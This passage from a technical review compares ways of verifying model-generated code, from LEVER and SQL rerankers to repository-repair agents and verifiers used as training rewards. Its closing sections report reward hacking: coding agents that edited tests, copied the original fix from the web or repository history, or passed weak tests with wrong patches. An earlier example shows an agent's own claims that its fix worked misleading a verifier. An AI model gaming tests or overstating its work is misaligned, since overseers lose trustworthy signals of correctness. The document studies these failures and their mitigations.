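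A verifier trained on one generator's programs doesn't always work on another's. On Spider, Codex reached 81.7% with a verifier trained on InCoder's queries, almost the same as the 82.0% it reached with one trained on its own. But on GSM8K's development set, Codex scored 70.0% with a verifier trained on InCoder's programs, below the 72.1% it scored with filtering plus likelihood.

Ni and colleagues point out that transfer worked better between generators with similar shares of correct programs. On GSM8K, about 2% of InCoder's programs were correct, compared with 53% of Codex's. This gap can't fully explain how well transfer worked, because the shares on Spider were also far apart, at 9% and 64%. A verifier that has seen very few correct solutions may not have learned to recognize them.

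LEVER also has to run the code, so a query needs its database and a function needs arguments, and code from a language model may not be safe to execute. For MBPP, the arguments came from the benchmark's own three tests. The verifier received the type and value that the function returned on each test, but not the expected outputs. In the paper's sample input, the task is to raise every number in a list to the n-th power, and the verifier gets three returned lists, one of which starts 1, 4, 9, 16, without the arguments that produced them. The generator's prompt did include the first test with its expected answer. A user who has only a written request would have to supply arguments to use LEVER this way.

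### Retests and extensions

Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025), in *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, tried to select programs without executing them. Their system, RewardRanker, first trains a reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions to programming-contest problems, so that it scores the right one higher. The generator is then trained by reinforcement learning to write programs that the reward model scores highly. The high-scoring programs that fail tests are added to the reward model's training data, which targets the mistakes it is most likely to miss. Training requires tests, but the finished reranker uses only the instruction and the code.

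Sorokin and colleagues also retrained LEVER with DeepSeek-Coder models in place of Codex and T5. On MBPP, the generator alone scored 65.4%, LEVER 69.4% and RewardRanker 69.9%. If they used the standard test set of 500 problems, the half-point difference is two or three problems, too few to show that either method is better. LEVER's approach still worked with a newer generator, but a reranker that never runs the code could match it.

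*GradeSQL* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, tests LEVER's central idea more directly. Tritto, Farano and colleagues trained a yes-or-no verifier on SQL queries that they labelled, as in LEVER, by comparing results with the known answer. They tested it on BIRD, a harder benchmark than Spider, with 32 candidates per question from a 7-billion-parameter model built for SQL. Accuracy was 63.9% with a single sample, 66.0% after filtering out queries that crashed or returned nothing, 67.0% with voting on results, and 68.9% with the best verifier. Oracle accuracy was 80.6%, so the verifier achieved less than a third of the possible gain over a single sample.

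Tritto and colleagues then varied the input to a verifier with 7 billion parameters. It reached 68.2% with only the query, 67.7% with the query and its result, and 66.8% with only the result. Adding the result therefore didn't help, whereas LEVER's verifiers lost 3.0 to 6.6 points on SQL without it. The first two scores differ by only about seven questions out of 1,534, which isn't good evidence that adding the result lowers accuracy.

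Two differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Before training, Tritto and colleagues discarded queries that crashed, which removed the clearest signal an execution result can give. Their verifier was also about thirty times the size of T5-base, so it could probably detect more of the errors from the query alone.

Crashes may also have become less informative as generators improved. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 BIRD questions. Whether a query ran and returned any rows predicted its correctness no better than chance, because wrong queries usually ran too.

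The form of the execution result also matters. LEVER's verifier uses the program's actual output, whereas the Verilog judge used pass/fail results from generated tests. Yang and colleagues found that those tests rejected 47% of the correct designs on VerilogEval-v2.

Richardson's study also tested whether trained verifiers work on new databases. It measured the chance that a verifier scores a random correct query above a random incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Fine-tuned verifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on databases used in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. A larger verifier and more varied training databases didn't close the gap. Unlike LEVER, these verifiers weren't given execution results. The measure also compares queries for different questions, while a reranker only has to compare candidates for the same question. LEVER's gain on Spider, where the test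 databases are all new, suggests that a verifier can still be useful for reranking on new databases.

On the new databases, GPT-4o scored 0.71 without any training for the task, better than the fine-tuned verifiers. Ni and colleagues had prompted the code models of 2022 to judge candidates from a few examples, and this did worse than filtering plus likelihood. In Richardson's main comparison, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 0.77 as judges, while the query's log-probability and agreement between samples both scored about 0.67.

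Some recent systems give a reasoning model the kind of input that LEVER introduced. The verifier in *R³-SQL* (2026) takes the question, the database structure and two candidate queries, each with its execution result. It writes out its reasoning about how the candidates differ before choosing one.

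## Checking code with and without running it

An execution-free check only reads a program, while an execution-based check also uses what happens when the program runs. In the squaring example, anyone who knows Python well can reject `x ^ 2` by reading it. Someone who knows less Python can reject it by running it on 3 and getting 1 instead of 9. But running code can mislead, because the wrong program `x * 2` returns the right answer for the input 2.

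Coder-Reviewer reranking can work without training or execution, while LEVER needs both. The table compares them with the main alternatives.

| Method | Runs the code | Also needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-Reviewer | Optional | The model's token probabilities | Generic programs that roughly fit the instruction |
| Trained judge, such as RewardRanker | No | Programs labelled right or wrong | Bugs that are hard to see in the code |
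| Agreement, such as MBR-Exec | Yes | Test inputs | Mistakes that most candidates share |
| Generated tests, such as CodeT | Yes | A model that can predict the right outputs | Misreadings that the tests repeat |
| LEVER | Yes | Training problems with known answers, and inputs or a database | Wrong results that look plausible |

### The two papers side by side

With code-davinci-002, LEVER scored 7.4 points higher than Coder-Reviewer on Spider and 2.0 points higher than the Reviewer score alone on MBPP. It also beat MBR-Exec by 6.7 points on Spider and 5.9 on MBPP. But LEVER had advantages that the other methods lacked. It chose from 50 or 100 candidates instead of 25, and its verifier had trained on hundreds or thousands of problems from each benchmark's own training set. The prompts differed too. A fair test would give both methods the same candidates.

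The two-point gap on MBPP is ten problems out of 500, and the larger pool alone could explain it. For short Python functions, a user with no training data may lose little by choosing the simpler method. The gap on Spider is wider, and LEVER's training probably explains part of it.

### What false positives do

A verifier that makes few mistakes can still accept mostly wrong programs if correct ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 candidate programs for a problem and 10% are correct. If the verifier accepts 90% of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 90 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of the candidates are correct, the same verifier accepts 9 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15% are correct.

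In general, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. More sampling makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but if the system picks an accepted program at random, that program is no more likely to be correct.

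Over a whole set of problems, more sampling can lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose half the problems are of the easier kind and half are of the harder kind. With one sample per problem, the verifier accepts a program for about 10% of the problems, and 51% of those programs are correct. With unlimited samples, it accepts a program for every problem, and 41% are correct. The system solves many more problems, but it also returns a wrong program for the other 59%.

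*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this argument on real models. It used the original unit tests in HumanEval or MBPP as the verifier, then checked the programs that passed against the stricter tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

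Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some of them, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked sample from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them match that single sample. Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a value of -4. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they didn't count the computation used. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and the programs that pass later are mostly for hard problems, where false positives are more common.

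The same problem exists in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual marking that persisted however many solutions the model sampled. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds a theoretical account in which the loss depends on both the generator and the verifier's errors.

This ceiling applies to systems that accept or reject each program separately. Coder-Reviewer and LEVER rank the candidates, so they can do better than a random pick among the acceptable ones if their scores are still informative near the top. LEVER's verifier was often weak there. The ceiling also rises if the verifier improves. In the harder invented problem, if the verifier accepted 0.5% of wrong programs instead of 5%, the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise from 15% to about 65%.

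### Agents that repair whole repositories

By 2025, researchers were using both kinds of check on coding agents. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to existing software. Its trajectory is the record of its thoughts, commands and their outputs. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real issues, or problem reports, from GitHub. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes hidden tests for the fix without breaking tests that passed before.

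In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built more than 8,100 training tasks from past code changes and had a language model write the problem reports. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent that resolved 34.4% of the benchmark's issues in one attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, it produced at least one correct patch for 64.4%, so always selecting a correct patch when there was one could have raised the score by 30 percentage points.

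For their execution-based verifier, they trained a second agent to write tests. It explores the repository, studies the existing tests and writes a script with ten new ones. The system first keeps the patches that do best on the repository's existing tests, then ranks them by how many new tests they pass.

The execution-free verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model. Like LEVER's verifier, it was trained to answer "yes" or "no", but it first read the issue, the trajectory and the patch. "Execution-free" is a loose name, because the trajectory contains the output of every command the agent ran. The model can therefore read execution results, but only those the agent happened to produce.

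Each verifier stopped improving at about the same level, 43.7% with tests and 42.8% without. The generated tests often failed to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the original, faulty code, and many others failed on the correct fix, mainly because the tests had bugs. A few tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues.

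The execution-free verifier had a different weakness. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, which they took as a sign that the full version relied on the agent's commentary. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because removing the trajectory also removes the command outputs. More direct evidence comes from one of their examples, in which the verifier accepted a wrong patch and gave most weight to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had covered the edge cases.

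Combining the two verifiers raised accuracy to 51.0%. The hybrid keeps only the patches with the highest execution-free scores, then picks the one that passes the most tests, using the execution-free score to break ties. Keeping only the top patches also limits the damage from toxic tests. Without that step, accuracy was 49.8%. Much of the gain came from tests that the repositories already had. With only those tests, the hybrid scored 47.4%, and the generated tests added the remaining 3.6 points.

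### Inputs that separate candidates

More tests help little if all the candidates produce the same outputs on them. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for inputs on which candidates produce different outputs. The model receives a contest problem and two candidate programs, runs them on inputs it chooses, and uses the results to write a small program that generates a test input. In training, the reward was 1 if the input was valid and the two candidates' outputs differed, 0 if the outputs matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

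As in MBR-Exec, the system then compares the candidates' outputs with each other, so it doesn't need the correct output. On each input, every program in the largest group with matching outputs gets a vote, and the system returns the program with the most votes.

Ma and colleagues tested the trained verifier on five sets of contest problems, with up to 64 candidates and 512 test inputs per problem. On USA Computing Olympiad problems, a 30-billion-parameter generator scored 74.5% with the verifier, compared with 70.2% with voting on randomly generated inputs, 69.8% with CodeT, 68.5% with standard MBR-Exec, and 62.8% with a random pick. Across all five sets and both generators, the verifier scored 4.6 to 13.2 points higher than a random pick and 0.1 to 4.4 points higher than the best rival method.

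A general-purpose reward model that only read the code scored 61.9% on the olympiad problems, no better than chance. It had 8 billion parameters and no special training for contest programs, so its score is weak evidence against checks that don't run the code in general.

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, but the vote still favours the majority. Searching for such inputs can be useful even without a vote. In one case, the verifier found an input for which two programs that had both passed the benchmark's tests returned 159 and 167. The program that returned 167 had broken a rule of the problem, so the benchmark had counted a wrong program as correct.

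### Stronger execution-free checks

Execution-free verifiers for repository agents also improved. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. With 32 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best test-based verifier in the comparison reached 54.6% and 67.6% for the same two models.

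Much of this gain may come from reading the whole trajectory. Most earlier verifiers could read only about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the trajectories and reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 74.4% when it could read 256,000 tokens. The amount of training data also mattered. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over a correct one.

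SWE-RM doesn't run code when it scores a patch, but its training labels came from tests, so errors in the tests can affect its scores. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 trajectories from another agent's training data. In 19.4% of them, the patch had passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case the issue described.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, checked code without training a model or running tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and wrote a weighted checklist of what a good patch should do, and GPT-5 scored 16 candidate patches against it. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the checklist reached 54.2%, compared with 49.0% for tests that Claude wrote and 50.2% for GPT-5 judging the patches directly. With Qwen3-32B, the three scores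 were 40.6%, 33.6% and 37.1%. The judges were much stronger than the models that wrote the patches, so the method may help less when the two are equally capable.

A later test suggests that choosing among finished attempts can be poor value with stronger agents. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 three times on each issue. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised accuracy from 75.5% to 82.2%, but using MiniMax-M2.7 itself as the judge raised it to only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost. The judge used the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which averages all the ratings a model might give, weighted by their probabilities, and so produces fewer ties than a single rating.

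Zou and colleagues got more from checking the agent's steps as it worked. A 4-billion-parameter verifier scored each proposed action. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the verifier chose among them. The agent proposed alternatives on about 3% of steps, which raised accuracy to 77.2% for 9% more cost, not counting the verifier's own computation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing among finished attempts and checking steps each gained about 1.7 points, but the first cost 4.2 times as much as a single run and the second 1.13 times. The gains are close in size to the variation between runs, so the difference in cost is the firmer result.

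### Verifiers as training rewards

A verifier can also be used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a program or patch, receives the verifier's score as a reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Verifier errors can do more harm here than in selection, because rewarding a wrong program makes the model more likely to write similar ones, while selecting a wrong program spoils only one answer.

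Shum and colleagues found that a verifier can be good at selection and still be a bad reward. Two of their early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was stable with the first as the reward and collapsed with the second. Selection only requires a correct patch to score highest, while training uses the scores of all the patches, including the incorrect ones.

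They therefore measured two further properties. The first, which Richardson also measured, was how often correct candidates outscore incorrect ones. It was 0.095 higher for the verifier that worked. The second was calibration, or how closely the scores match the actual share of correct patches. For example, a verifier is overconfident if only 60% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct. The working verifier's calibration error was about a third of the other's. Because it was better on both measures, we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

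In the main training experiment, adding SWE-RM's score to the test results raised single-attempt accuracy from 51.8% with tests alone to 54.8%. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, a model trained with a poorly calibrated verifier scored only 21.0%, compared with 33.3% for the model trained with tests alone.

A model under training can also learn to exploit the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba describes agents that looked up the original fix online, searched the repository's history for it, or edited the tests. Trajectories in which the agent found a copy of the solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on test results would reinforce this behavior.

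The team responded by removing tasks with faulty instructions or tests and by monitoring the agent's behaviour as well as its final patch. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of issues resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates cover the same set of issues, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone looking only at the tests would have judged the first model better, even though the later one resolved more issues legitimately.

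Weak tests don't always lead to hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 MBPP problems, basing the reward on either the original tests or about a hundred extra ones per problem. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false positives were programs with real bugs. But false positives didn't become more common over 400 training steps, and the models trained with the two sets of tests scored within 0.2 points of each other on new problems. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded them without teaching the model to find more. A model that writes one short function has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can search the web and edit the tests.
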